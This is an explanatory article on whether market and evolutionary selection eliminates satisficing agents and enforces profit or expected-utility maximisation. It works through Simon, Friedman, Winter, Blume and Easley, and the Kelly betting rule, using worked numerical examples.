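# Whether selection eliminates satisficers and enforces expected-utility maximisation

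## What satisficing, maximising and selection mean

In economics and decision theory, a maximiser is an agent that picks the option ranking highest on some stated objective, such as profit. A satisficer accepts an option once it is good enough, meaning that it reaches a threshold called the aspiration level, and does not look for the best one. Economists usually model people and firms as maximisers, although few would claim that people and firms really work out the best available course of action. One long-standing defence of this practice appeals to selection. According to this argument, agents who settle for less than the best earn less, grow more slowly and eventually disappear, so the survivors behave like maximisers even if none of them ever calculated anything. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman gave the best-known versions of the argument in the early 1950s. Biologists have a parallel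 argument about animals, with offspring in place of profit.

How much the argument proves depends on what its terms mean. "Maximising" in particular has several meanings in this literature, and an agent can maximise in one sense while failing badly in another.

### Simon's satisficer

Herbert Simon introduced the satisficer to economics in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The paper proposed a replacement for "economic man", the textbook agent who knows nearly everything relevant about his situation, has a complete and stable ranking of outcomes, and can compute which action leads to the highest-ranked outcome he can reach. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex.

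Simon's model contains a set of options, the outcomes each option might lead to, and a pay-off function V that assigns a value to every outcome s. The standard theory lets V take any number of values, but Simon restricted it to two, with V(s) = 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and V(s) = 0 if it is not. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, but a sensible seller would surely prefer $25,000. He replied, first, that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before the next one comes, so the seller may never get to choose between the two prices. Second, if additional money soon stops mattering much to the seller, a function with a single step is a tolerable approximation to the true one.

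The agent searches by examining options in sequence and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon tried this method on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but because he was looking for a good move rather than the best one, he could choose after examining fewer than 100. The method also works when options differ in several respects. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

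An agent with a fixed threshold may find nothing that meets it, or may accept almost anything. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, a principle he admitted was vague. He also allowed an agent that keeps failing to widen the range of options it considers without changing its aspiration level, and more persistent agents rely more on widening the range. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) summarise the basic procedure in *Satisficing*. The agent sets an aspiration level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the agent changes the level by some amount and searches again. They also note that the word "satisficing" came a year after the idea, in a 1956 paper in which Simon described an organism that keeps itself alive despite very limited intelligence.

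*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. The agent scores each option by subtracting the aspiration level from the option's average pay-off and multiplying the result by the share of past trials spent on that option. When some option exceeds the aspiration level, the score favours options the agent has already tried often, and it stays with them. When every option falls short, all the scores are negative and the least-tried options have the least negative ones, so an agent with an unattainable aspiration keeps switching and never settles. In computer simulations, the agent lost less pay-off, compared with always choosing the best option, when it could revise its aspiration based on what it had observed.

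### Three things called maximising

Maximising literally means computing the best option and taking it. How demanding this is depends on the measure used. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, imagines a simple machine that reads a list of options one after another, and counts the internal states the machine needs to choose. A machine that always ends with the best option has to keep track of the best one so far, so it needs nearly as many states as there are options. A satisficing machine only has to record that no satisfactory option has appeared yet.

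As Artinger and colleagues report, Friedman held that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts accurately enough, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An as-if maximiser is therefore an agent that behaves as a maximiser would, whether or not it computes anything. In an example from Simon's appendix, a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers can compute, for each day, the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price. This acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing today and continuing. The seller then takes the first offer above that price, as a satisficer would. A neighbour who uses the same acceptance prices out of habit will produce the same record of sales. Their behaviour differs only when the market changes, because the first seller's prices will change with it and the neighbour's may not.

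*We Are Optimizers*, a paper on whether satisficing can be rational, distinguishes the instrumental satisficer, who stops searching because time and effort have better uses, from the genuine satisficer, who would stop even if the time saved had no other use. It discusses Patricia Greenspan's example of a traveller content on the Italian Riviera who turns down a trip to Rome that would make her happier. If she has seven days, each worth 10 units on the Riviera, staying yields 70. Going to Rome also yields 70, because the journey uses up one day, the remaining six are worth 12 units each, and the hassle subtracts 2. One more unit of hassle would make staying the best choice, and one less would make going better. She stays in every case, so whether she satisfices depends on how she reasons and cannot be inferred from the option she selects. Selection gives competitors no advantage over an instrumental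 satisficer who judges the value of time correctly, because such an agent loses nothing by stopping.

The remaining meaning concerns neither computation nor profit. It is consistency among choices, in a sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made precise in the 1940s. Their agent chooses among lotteries, each of which attaches probabilities to outcomes, and the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

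- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

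Whenever preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = Σ p(s) · u(s),

where p(s) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome s. The function u is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to agents to whom nobody has handed any probabilities. As Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, summarise it, six conditions on behaviour and one purely mathematical condition are enough to yield both a probability distribution and a utility function for the agent. An expected-utility maximiser is any agent whose choices fit such a formula. Whether the agent has ever heard of it is irrelevant.

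The axioms don't restrict what u depends on. u may rise with profit, stay constant once profit passes a certain sum, or fall as profit rises. Someone who consistently aimed to lose money would satisfy all four axioms.

### Where the meanings separate

We can write Simon's two values for a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level a as a utility function, with u(x) = 1 if x is at least a and u(x) = 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that it reaches a. Artinger and colleagues point out that maximising the chance of success, as in Karl Borch's 1968 model of a decision maker who wants to avoid bankruptcy, is computationally the same as maximising this step function. An agent that ranks lotteries this way therefore satisfies every axiom.

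Doing so may cost it a lot of money. Suppose the house seller, whose aspiration level is $15,000, can take a certain $16,000 or a deal that pays $40,000 with probability 0.95 and $10,000 otherwise. The certain sum has an expected utility of 1 and the deal 0.95, so the seller takes the $16,000, even though the deal pays $38,500 on average. The seller satisfies the axioms but earns on average $22,500 less per sale than a competitor who maximises expected receipts.

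Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, prove something similar for an agent that must learn about its options by trying them. They define several goals in terms of a threshold, such as choosing options whose average reward is above it, and show that each resulting problem is equivalent to a standard problem with a maximising objective. Shinriki and colleagues observe that if the threshold lies midway between the best option and the second best, only the best one qualifies, so satisficing and maximising are equivalent.

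The step function makes the agent indifferent between $16,000 and $25,000, but a satisficer who meets both in succession takes whichever comes first, so its choice depends on order. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) work out how far choices can depend on order and still fit a utility function. Their condition is that removing an unchosen option from the list must never change the choice. They prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when it picks from the top-ranked options in the list and, within each group of tied options, always takes the first or always takes the last. A satisficer with a fixed threshold meets the condition because it sorts options into two classes and takes the first satisfactory one or, if there are none, the last option on the list. Order has to be irrelevant only when the ranking has no ties.

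A satisficer whose aspiration moves can fail the condition. Suppose the seller starts by asking for $15,000 and lowers the aspiration by $1,000 after each refusal. Faced with offers of $14,000 and $15,000, the seller gets $15,000 whichever comes first. But if an offer of $13,000 comes before them, the seller refuses it, lowers the aspiration to $14,000, and accepts the $14,000 offer if it comes next, without ever seeing the $15,000 one. The refused offer has changed the outcome, and no utility function over prices can reproduce this pattern, however it breaks ties. A utility function could represent the pattern if the utility of a price depended on the offers that came before it, but this approach fits almost any behaviour and so explains little. Another possibility, which is sometimes true, is that the seller learned something about the market from the low offer.

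Salant proves that, within his model, every rule simpler than utility maximisation depends on the order of the options. He also shows that the rules that best trade off utility against complexity are satisficing rules with several thresholds, which shift according to what the agent has already seen. As an example of order dependence, he cites a 1981 internal study in which American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53 per cent of the time.

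### Selection

Selection is a change in the shares of types in a population that happens because some types grow, survive or attract imitators more than others. It requires that different agents follow different rules, and that an agent, or whoever takes over its resources, keeps following the same rule. The rules must also cause types to grow at different rates. If growth depends on luck rather than the rule, shares will drift but no rule will gain systematically.

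The standard formula is the replicator equation. Let xᵢ be the share of type i and fᵢ its fitness, the quantity that determines how fast it grows. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

where f̄ is the average fitness in the population, with each type weighted by its share. A type gains share while its fitness is above the average and loses share while it is below. Since the right-hand side contains xᵢ as a factor, a type that starts at zero stays at zero. Selection spreads rules that somebody already follows, and does not invent new ones.

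Suppose that two types each hold half of all wealth, and that one grows at 5 per cent a period and the other at 3. After one period the slower type has 1.03/(1.03 + 1.05) of the total, or 49.5 per cent. Each further period multiplies the ratio of slower to faster by 1.03/1.05, roughly 0.981. After 100 periods the ratio is 0.146 and the slower type holds about 13 per cent of the total. Its share falls below 1 per cent after some 240 periods. The replicator equation gives the same figures if fitness is the growth rate of wealth, meaning the average change per period in its logarithm. The slower type still gets richer as it loses share, and after 100 periods it has nineteen times its initial wealth. If a period is a year, a two-point handicap in growth, which most investors would think enormous, takes a century to reduce a type from half of all wealth to about an eighth.

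These figures assume perfect persistence. If one per cent of the faster type's wealth passes each period to people who follow the slower rule, perhaps because heirs do not adopt their parents' habits, the slower type no longer dwindles. Its share settles at a little over half, even though the faster type keeps its growth advantage.

A type survives if its share does not go to zero, vanishes if it does, and dominates if its share goes to one. In the example with perfect persistence, the slower type vanishes and the faster type dominates, but only in the limit. In the example with heirs, both survive. Both can also survive under frequency dependence, where fitness depends on how common each type is.

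The market selection hypothesis is that competition transfers resources to rational agents until they alone determine market outcomes. It combines questions that need separate answers. Whether satisficers vanish depends on who else is present and how much satisficing slows growth. The type growing at 5 per cent need not be a maximiser. Both types could be satisficers, one with a higher aspiration level, in which case a satisficer would dominate.

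The survivors of selection need not maximise anything. The winner of a contest between two rules has the higher growth rate of the two, but a third rule that nobody followed might have beaten both. A survivor that does maximise something need not maximise expected utility. The max-min rule, one of the classical rules Simon lists, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An agent that follows it maximises a definite quantity but violates continuity, since no chance of a bad outcome is small enough for it to disregard. The house seller with the fixed threshold, by contrast, satisfies every axiom but would steadily lose share to anyone who cared about the other $22,500.

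## The argument that competition leaves only profit maximisers

Economists turned to selection during a dispute about how businessmen set prices. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces the dispute to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen use a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production and ignore the textbook calculation, which compares the revenue from one more unit with the cost of making it. Between 1950 and 1953, Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman each argued that competition could make economic theory useful even if businessmen do not reason as the theory describes. Their claims differ in strength, though later writers often treat the three arguments as one.

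### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, doubted that a firm could maximise profit even if it wanted to. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. If one investment has the higher average profit and another the narrower spread, neither is "the maximum", and the firm's choice depends on its attitude to risk. Alchian took this point from the economist Gerhard Tintner. Alchian proposed starting from results, since firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. To survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, not the largest possible one. It earns that profit by doing better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

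Firms can survive by luck alone. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. He also borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if heirs took over, a dozen or so after a thousand. So we can't treat a firm's survival for a century as evidence of skill until we know how many firms started.

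Alchian thought that economists could keep most of their predictions. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour. An economist can predict this without assuming that any firm responded to the wage.

Enke made a stronger claim in 1951, in a passage that *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes. He argued that when firms compete actively, only those close to the best possible position will eventually earn the normal profits they need to survive. Normal profit is the return that the owners' capital could earn elsewhere. Whether firms get there by luck or skill, he argued, economists can predict the industry's behaviour as if each firm knew how to maximise long-run profit.

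In 1953 Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that a business will prosper and acquire resources to expand if its behaviour happens to match informed maximisation. Otherwise it will lose resources and can continue only with outside help. He concluded that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis".

An example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a product sells for $10, and some firms make it for $9.50 and others for $9, with normal profit included in the cost. Nobody uses an available method that would cost $7. By Alchian's standard, every firm survives for now. If the $9 firms expand until the price falls to $9, the $9.50 firms disappear, as Enke would expect. The remaining firms are near the best possible position only if one of them has found a method that costs close to $7. An economist who follows Friedman and assumes maximisation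 will predict a price of $7, which may be $2 too low for as long as no firm finds such a method.

### What Friedman's conclusion requires

Friedman did not list his premises, but his conclusion needs at least these:

- Some firms already maximise profit, or behave as if they did.
- Firms keep their decision rules for long enough that the results can affect their size.
- Higher profit leads to faster growth.
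- The most profitable rule remains the most profitable as the market changes.
- Selection has enough time to work before conditions change.

Competition cannot favour a rule that no firm follows. Alchian stressed that success goes to the best of the actions that firms actually try, not to the best of all possible actions. One reply is that, with enough firms, one will try the best action by chance. Alchian himself noted that if enough people bet at random on eight horse races, one of them will pick all eight winners. But with ten horses in each race there are 100 million possible sets of bets, and a firm choosing products, methods, locations and prices faces many more combinations. Another reply is that firms learn, both by experimenting and by copying successful rivals, and a bad copy sometimes turns out better than the original. Alchian compared experimenting to the movements of a nearsighted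 grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but may have to descend before it can reach the top of the mound. Learning makes good rules more common but does not guarantee that any firm finds the best one.

Decision rules must also persist, because firms grow as a result of past choices but use their added wealth to make future ones. Someone who has picked eight winners at random has more money to bet on the ninth race but no better chance of winning it. Friedman allowed a firm's behaviour to come from habit or from chance, but only habit persists for selection to act on. Defenders can answer that firms do act from habit. Alchian mentioned conventional mark-ups and standard accounting ratios, which firms copy from successful predecessors and then keep. But a firm that always makes 1,000 units, even if that is the most profitable quantity today, will still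 make 1,000 if its costs change, whereas a maximiser would adjust. Economists assume maximisation largely to predict such adjustments. They can still hope, as in Alchian's wage example, that the population of firms will adjust even though individual firms do not.

Higher profit makes a firm grow only if someone reinvests it. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002) presents a model in which each firm has one owner, who divides its revenue between his own consumption and next period's inputs. In the simplest version, he reinvests a fraction β of revenue, where β is his discount factor, the weight he gives to consumption one period later. If the firm turns each dollar of inputs into r dollars of revenue, its capital is multiplied by βr each period. If a maximiser earns r = 1.12 and its owner reinvests 92 per cent, while a less profitable rival earns 1.08 and reinvests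 96 per cent, their capital grows by factors of 1.030 and 1.037, so the maximiser's market share shrinks towards zero. Friedman's defenders can fairly reply that owners who use bad decision rules are not generally more patient. When profits are random, however, a firm that maximises expected profit may also run a greater risk of bankruptcy.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who extended the selection argument, pointed out that the ranking of rules by profitability may change with market conditions. Rapid expansion may be the most profitable policy when few firms follow it but ruinous when most do. In some industries the ranking is stable. For example, if firms make one identical product from one input, a cheaper method is more profitable than a more expensive one at any price. The strength of Friedman's argument depends heavily on how closely real industries resemble this case.

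Selection takes longer when the handicap is smaller. A firm that loses 20 per cent of its capital each year has about a tenth left after ten years. But the two-point handicap in growth from the earlier example took generations to have much effect, and a satisficer with a high aspiration level may have a smaller one. Meanwhile the best rule may change, as it does when the petrol stations move to another road.

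Tjalling Koopmans raised a different kind of objection in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximisation because competition penalises departures from it, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself". A model of the selection process would show when firms end up behaving like maximisers and what happens in the meantime, which economists can't learn by assuming maximisation.

### How satisficing firms can reach the competitive outcome

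Winter had begun to build such models in his doctoral dissertation, finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls examining simple model industries and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) proved that a competitive industry of satisficing firms can reach the same outcome as an industry of profit maximisers. In the model, a firm keeps its decision rule as long as the rule earns a satisfactory profit, and searches for another when it does not. A few firms, the "innovating remnant", try new rules even when they are doing well.

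For example, suppose that firms can make a product by methods that cost $10, $9 or $8 a unit, including normal profit, and that each firm is satisfied if it covers its cost. At first every firm uses the $10 method and the price is $10. All of them are satisfied, so without the innovating remnant no firm would search for a cheaper method, and the industry would keep using the $10 method even though the $8 one exists.

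If a member of the remnant tries the $9 method, it earns $1 a unit above normal profit and expands. The extra output pushes the price below $10, and firms using the old method start to make losses. Because their profits are no longer satisfactory, they search too, and those that find nothing better shrink and disappear. Once the price reaches $9, the remaining firms are satisfied and stop searching, until a member of the remnant finds the $8 method and the process repeats.

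When every firm uses the $8 method and the price is $8, a firm that tries any other method loses money and switches back. Costs are now as low as they can be, price equals cost, and firms produce as much as customers will buy at that price. An industry of maximisers would have reached the same position at once. In the satisficing industry, no firm compared all the methods, and most searched only when falling prices forced them to.

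This result requires that search can reach every method, that profitable firms expand, and that demand and technology do not change. It also requires firms so small that none of them holds back output to keep the price up. Even then, the process can be slow. If only one of 1,000 possible methods is best, and five innovators each try one method at random every year, they will take 200 years on average to find it. Fifty innovators would take 20. The share of firms still using other methods may be small in the long run, but its size matters a great deal for describing the industry now.

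Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, built these ideas into a general theory in which firms follow decision rules, search for better ones, and lose market share to more profitable rivals. Blume and Easley's survey describes a version in which prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms pay for growth from retained earnings, the profits they keep in the business. If every firm reinvests all its profits, the less profitable firms steadily lose share, like the slower-growing type in the earlier example, and in the long run the industry looks as if every firm maximised profit. Because prices are fixed, the most profitable firm stays the most profitable, so the changes in ranking that worried Nelson and Winter cannot occur.

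In Guo Ying Luo's 1995 model, firms do not search deliberately either. They enter the industry with randomly drawn outputs, never change them, and leave when losses exhaust their wealth. If entry continues and each firm is small relative to the market, the industry approaches the competitive outcome.

Another invented example illustrates Enke's claim by showing how stronger competition narrows the range of behaviour that can survive. Suppose that a firm making q units has an average cost, in dollars, of 8 + 2((q − 100)/50)². Average cost is lowest, at $8, for a firm making 100 units, and rises to $10 for firms making 50 or 150. At a price of $10, any firm making between 50 and 150 units avoids losses. Entrants add to total output and push the price down. At $8.50 only firms making between 75 and 125 units avoid losses, and at $8.02 only those making between 95 and 105.

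The surviving firms all produce close to the most profitable output, although none of them chose it. They cannot respond to changed circumstances, so if new machinery moves the lowest-cost output to 140 units, they will keep making about 100 until other firms replace them. The industry behaves like a set of maximisers only after enough new firms have entered.

### When prices change as firms grow

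Blume and Easley's 2002 model keeps growth from retained earnings but lets prices respond to what firms produce. It partly confirms Friedman's argument. If two firms have equally patient owners and the same technology, but only one maximises profit, the other's share of capital goes to zero, provided it repeatedly does worse by at least some minimum proportion. The proof also assumes that investment in the inferior firm does not have increasing returns. If the economy settles into a steady state that small disturbances do not upset, prices and outputs are exactly those of the textbook competitive equilibrium.

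But the economy may never settle. Blume and Easley show this with two firms that use the same input to make two products, x and y. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes one unit of x and 0.1 of y, and firm 2 makes one unit of y and hardly any x. Both firms maximise profit, and their owners reinvest the same fraction of revenue. Consumers want roughly equal amounts of the two products and don't readily substitute one for the other. When firm 1 has a large share of the capital, x is plentiful and its price collapses, so firm 1 makes a loss and shrinks. Then y becomes plentiful, and firm 2 makes a loss.

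Let k be firm 1's share of capital. With one unit of input available in total, outputs are

x = k + 0.001(1 − k) and y = 0.1k + (1 − k),

and firm 1's share in the next period is

k′ = k · (x^(ρ−1) + 0.1y^(ρ−1)) / (x^ρ + y^ρ).

ρ describes how easily consumers replace one product with the other. They hardly care which they get if ρ is close to 1, and insist on nearly fixed proportions if it is far below zero. At ρ = −3, firm 1's share in the competitive equilibrium is about 53 per cent. If the share starts at 60 per cent, the formula gives 40 per cent in the next period, then 81, then 33. The corrections overshoot, so the shares move away from equilibrium. Blume and Easley calculate that the equilibrium is stable only when ρ is above −1.49. Just below that value, the shares alternate between two levels. As ρ falls further, they cycle among four levels, then more, and eventually fluctuate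 without a regular pattern.

Every firm in this economy maximises profit with the technology it has, so there are no non-maximisers for selection to remove. Yet consumers never receive the mix of products they would in competitive equilibrium. The textbook model's price predictions would be wrong in every period, even though its assumption about each firm was correct.

With four firms, efficient producers can disappear altogether. In Blume and Easley's next example, a unit of input yields the following amounts:

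| Firm | Product x | Product y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 waste input. For instance, giving 30 per cent of the input to firm 1 and 70 per cent to firm 2 produces 0.335 of x and 0.73 of y, more of both products than firm 4 makes from the same amount. In competitive equilibrium only firms 1 and 2 would operate. But if consumers insist strongly enough on buying x and y in fixed proportions, only firms 3 and 4 survive. The outcome switches at about ρ = −7.6, where a 10 per cent change in relative prices changes the proportions people buy by only about 1 per cent.

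The likely reason is that returns multiply over time. A firm that doubles its capital in one period and loses 60 per cent in the next has less than it started with. Firm 4 makes substantial amounts of both products, so price swings hurt it less than they hurt a specialist, and over a whole cycle it can grow faster despite wasting input. Blume and Easley also let an entrepreneur with firm 1's efficient technology enter an economy of firms 3 and 4. In their simulations the newcomer loses everything, even when it starts with a third of all capital. If firms 1 and 2 merged, a single manager could divide the input between them correctly, and the inefficient firms would vanish.

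These examples refute the general claim that selection leads to efficiency, but they don't show how often it fails. In the four-firm case, consumers' demands are unusually rigid. The firms cannot change what they make, and nobody can store a product until its price recovers. Owners can foresee next period's prices perfectly but can invest only in their own firms.

Friedman might have answered that outside investors would prevent these cycles. The cycles do disappear if investors can move money freely and predict prices correctly, because nobody finances a firm that is about to make a loss. But then inefficient firms receive no money even at the start, so there are none for selection to eliminate. Investors' correct predictions produce the efficient outcome, and a defender of the argument has to explain how investors come to make them.

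If some investors make mistakes, an inefficient firm can last as long as its backers do. Blume and Easley add to their two-firm economy a third firm that produces 80 per cent as much as firm 2 from the same input. One investor always expects the prices of the competitive equilibrium. The other mistakenly puts 87.5 per cent of his money into firm 1 and the rest into the inefficient firm. His mistake changes actual prices, so the first investor's expectations are wrong too. Over a range of wealth, the mistaken investor earns the higher return because he holds more of firm 1 when it does better than expected. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than 99.94 per cent of it. Otherwise the mistaken investor keeps the inefficient firm in business with the outside resources that Friedman had mentioned as an exception.

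The result depends on how the first investor divides his money when he expects firms 1 and 2 to earn the same, and Blume and Easley chose a rule that produces the failure. Other rules lead back to equilibrium from any starting point. An investor who predicted returns correctly whatever other investors did would prevail in their examples, but he would need to know all their mistakes in advance. Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that competitive markets contain such people.

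### Satisficing firms and maximising industries

Satisficing describes how a firm decides, while the competitive outcome describes an industry's prices, costs and quantities. In Winter's theorem, an industry of satisficing firms reaches the same outcome as one of maximisers, whereas in Blume and Easley's cycles the firms maximise but the industry never reaches the competitive outcome. An industry's efficiency is therefore weak evidence that its firms maximise, and firms' use of rules of thumb is weak evidence that their industry is inefficient.

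Competition limits which satisficers can last because it changes the profit each rule earns. A firm that is content to lose money will exhaust its capital unless someone keeps replacing it. A firm that insists on normal profit and searches when it falls short can survive in the $8 industry if it finds the $8 method before its money runs out. How good a rule it needs depends on its rivals. If nobody innovates, the firm can keep the $10 method indefinitely, but where innovators are common it may have to replace its method every few years. Its aspiration to cover its costs can stay the same, although meeting it requires better and better methods as the price falls.

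## Which traders survive in asset markets

In the 1960s Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the selection argument to investors. They claimed that traders who forecast better than others would accumulate wealth, and that their growing influence would bring share prices close to true values. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the models that economists later built to examine this claim. An investor's returns are random and compound over time, so the investment rule with the highest average return may not make wealth grow fastest.

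### A bettor with favourable odds

Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds on heads. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of his wealth has 1 + f times as much after heads and 1 − f times as much after tails. In the long run 60 per cent of tosses land heads, so his growth rate of wealth is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2. A bettor's wealth therefore grows fastest with a stake of 20 per cent, at 0.6 × 0.1823 − 0.4 × 0.2231 = 0.020, or 2.0 per cent a round. Staking to maximise the growth rate is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility of wealth also follows this rule.

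A bettor who maximises the expected square root of his wealth chooses the stake that satisfies 0.6/√(1 + f) = 0.4/√(1 − f), which gives (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 2.25 and f = 0.385. His growth rate is 0.6 × 0.3254 − 0.4 × 0.4855 = 0.001. He knows the true probability, calculates correctly and satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but his wealth hardly grows, and it would shrink at any stake above about 39 per cent.

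Another bettor stakes 10 per cent after a win and 30 per cent after a loss. The formula gives growth of 0.0150 at the lower stake and 0.0147 at the higher one. He uses the lower stake in 60 per cent of rounds, so his average growth is 0.0149. No utility of wealth explains this behaviour if he knows the true probability. With $1,000 in hand he faces the same choice whether he won or lost the last toss, and an expected-utility maximiser would vary the stake only if indifferent between $100 and $300.

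| Stake | Growth rate per round | Wealth after 200 rounds with 120 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (Kelly rule) | 2.0 per cent | 56 times the initial sum |
| 10 per cent after a win, 30 after a loss | 1.5 per cent | about 20 times |
| 38 per cent (square-root utility) | 0.1 per cent | 1.2 times |

A satisficer who tries one stake after another and keeps the first that makes his wealth grow by at least 1 per cent a round will end up staking between 6 and 33 per cent of it. His wealth will grow much faster than the square-root maximiser's, though he will normally fall behind a Kelly bettor.

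A defender of expected utility could still represent the bettor with two stakes as maximising it, by attributing false beliefs to him. At even odds, someone with logarithmic utility who thinks heads has probability b stakes a fraction 2b − 1 of his wealth. He would stake 10 per cent after heads and 30 per cent after tails if he thought the probability of heads was 55 per cent after heads and 65 per cent after tails, which is the gambler's fallacy. Blume and Easley prove more generally that any procedure for forecasting the next state from past ones agrees with some prior belief updated by Bayes' rule. Savage's axioms therefore do not restrict a trader's forecasts, so if selection favours good forecasts, it enforces something the axioms do not require.

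### When traders set the odds

In a market, traders' purchases determine prices, whereas the bookmaker's odds stay the same however much anyone stakes. The simplest models use Arrow securities, each of which pays $1 if a particular state of the world occurs next period and nothing otherwise.

Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days, independently of earlier weather. Ann puts 60 per cent of her wealth into a security that pays $1 if it rains and 40 per cent into one that pays $1 if it is dry. Ben splits his wealth 80 to 20. If they start with equal wealth, the price of the rain security is the average of their shares, $0.70, and the dry one costs $0.30. After a rainy day, Ann has 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 times her previous wealth and Ben has 1.14 times his. After a dry day, Ann has 1.33 times hers and Ben has 0.67 times his.

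Ann loses money on rainy days, which are the majority, and yet she ends up with everything. The price cancels when we compare the two, and the logarithm of Ann's wealth relative to Ben's grows on average by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 a day. In general, if state s has true probability p(s) and a trader puts a share b(s) of her wealth into its security, the cost of her inaccuracy is the relative entropy

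D(b) = Σ p(s) · ln[p(s)/b(s)].

A trader's relative entropy is zero if her portfolio shares equal the true probabilities and positive otherwise. When traders reinvest everything, the one with the lowest relative entropy eventually holds all the wealth.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) points out that wealth in such a market moves exactly as a Bayesian's beliefs would. After one rainy day, Ann's share of total wealth falls from 50 to 43 per cent. Someone who initially thought Ann's and Ben's theories equally likely would now give Ann's a probability of 43 per cent. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) connects this with the replicator equation. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, a trader's share is multiplied by the probability he gave to the state that occurred and divided by the wealth-weighted average of all traders' probabilities for that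 state.

Selection may make prices less accurate. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60 per cent, and two traders with equal wealth believe it is 50 and 70 per cent. The price starts at 60, which is exactly right. But the first trader's belief is slightly closer to the truth as measured by relative entropy (0.0201 against 0.0226), so that trader slowly takes over the market and the price drifts to 50.

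In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow arbitrary rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among Arrow securities. They found that the market selects the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. If one trader's rule is always best by this measure, he eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if he were the only trader. One such rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and invest it in proportion to the true probabilities. Expected-utility maximisers follow this rule if they have logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience. Other maximisers may not, even if their beliefs are correct, and traders whose rules fit no rational preferences can drive them out.

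### Patience and accuracy

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, reached a conclusion much closer to Friedman's. Their traders choose both savings and portfolios to maximise expected utility over an unlimited future. Markets are complete, meaning traders can buy or sell a claim on consumption in every state at every date. If total output stays within fixed bounds, all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, then traders whose beliefs stay wrong vanish, whatever their attitudes to risk.

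Each trader in such a market buys claims until a further dollar is worth the same to him in every state and at every date. For Ann and Ben this implies that, after t periods,

u_B′(c_B) / u_A′(c_A) = K · (β_A/β_B)ᵗ · P_A/P_B.

The left side contains their marginal utilities, the value to each of a little more consumption. K is a constant that depends on initial wealth, and β is the discount factor. P_A and P_B are the probabilities that Ann and Ben gave in advance to the history that occurred. If they are equally patient and only Ann is right, P_A/P_B grows without limit. Ann's marginal utility cannot fall to zero because the amount she can consume is limited, so Ben's must rise without limit. In these models that happens only if his consumption falls to zero. It does so whatever the shape of his utility function, which affects only how fast it falls.

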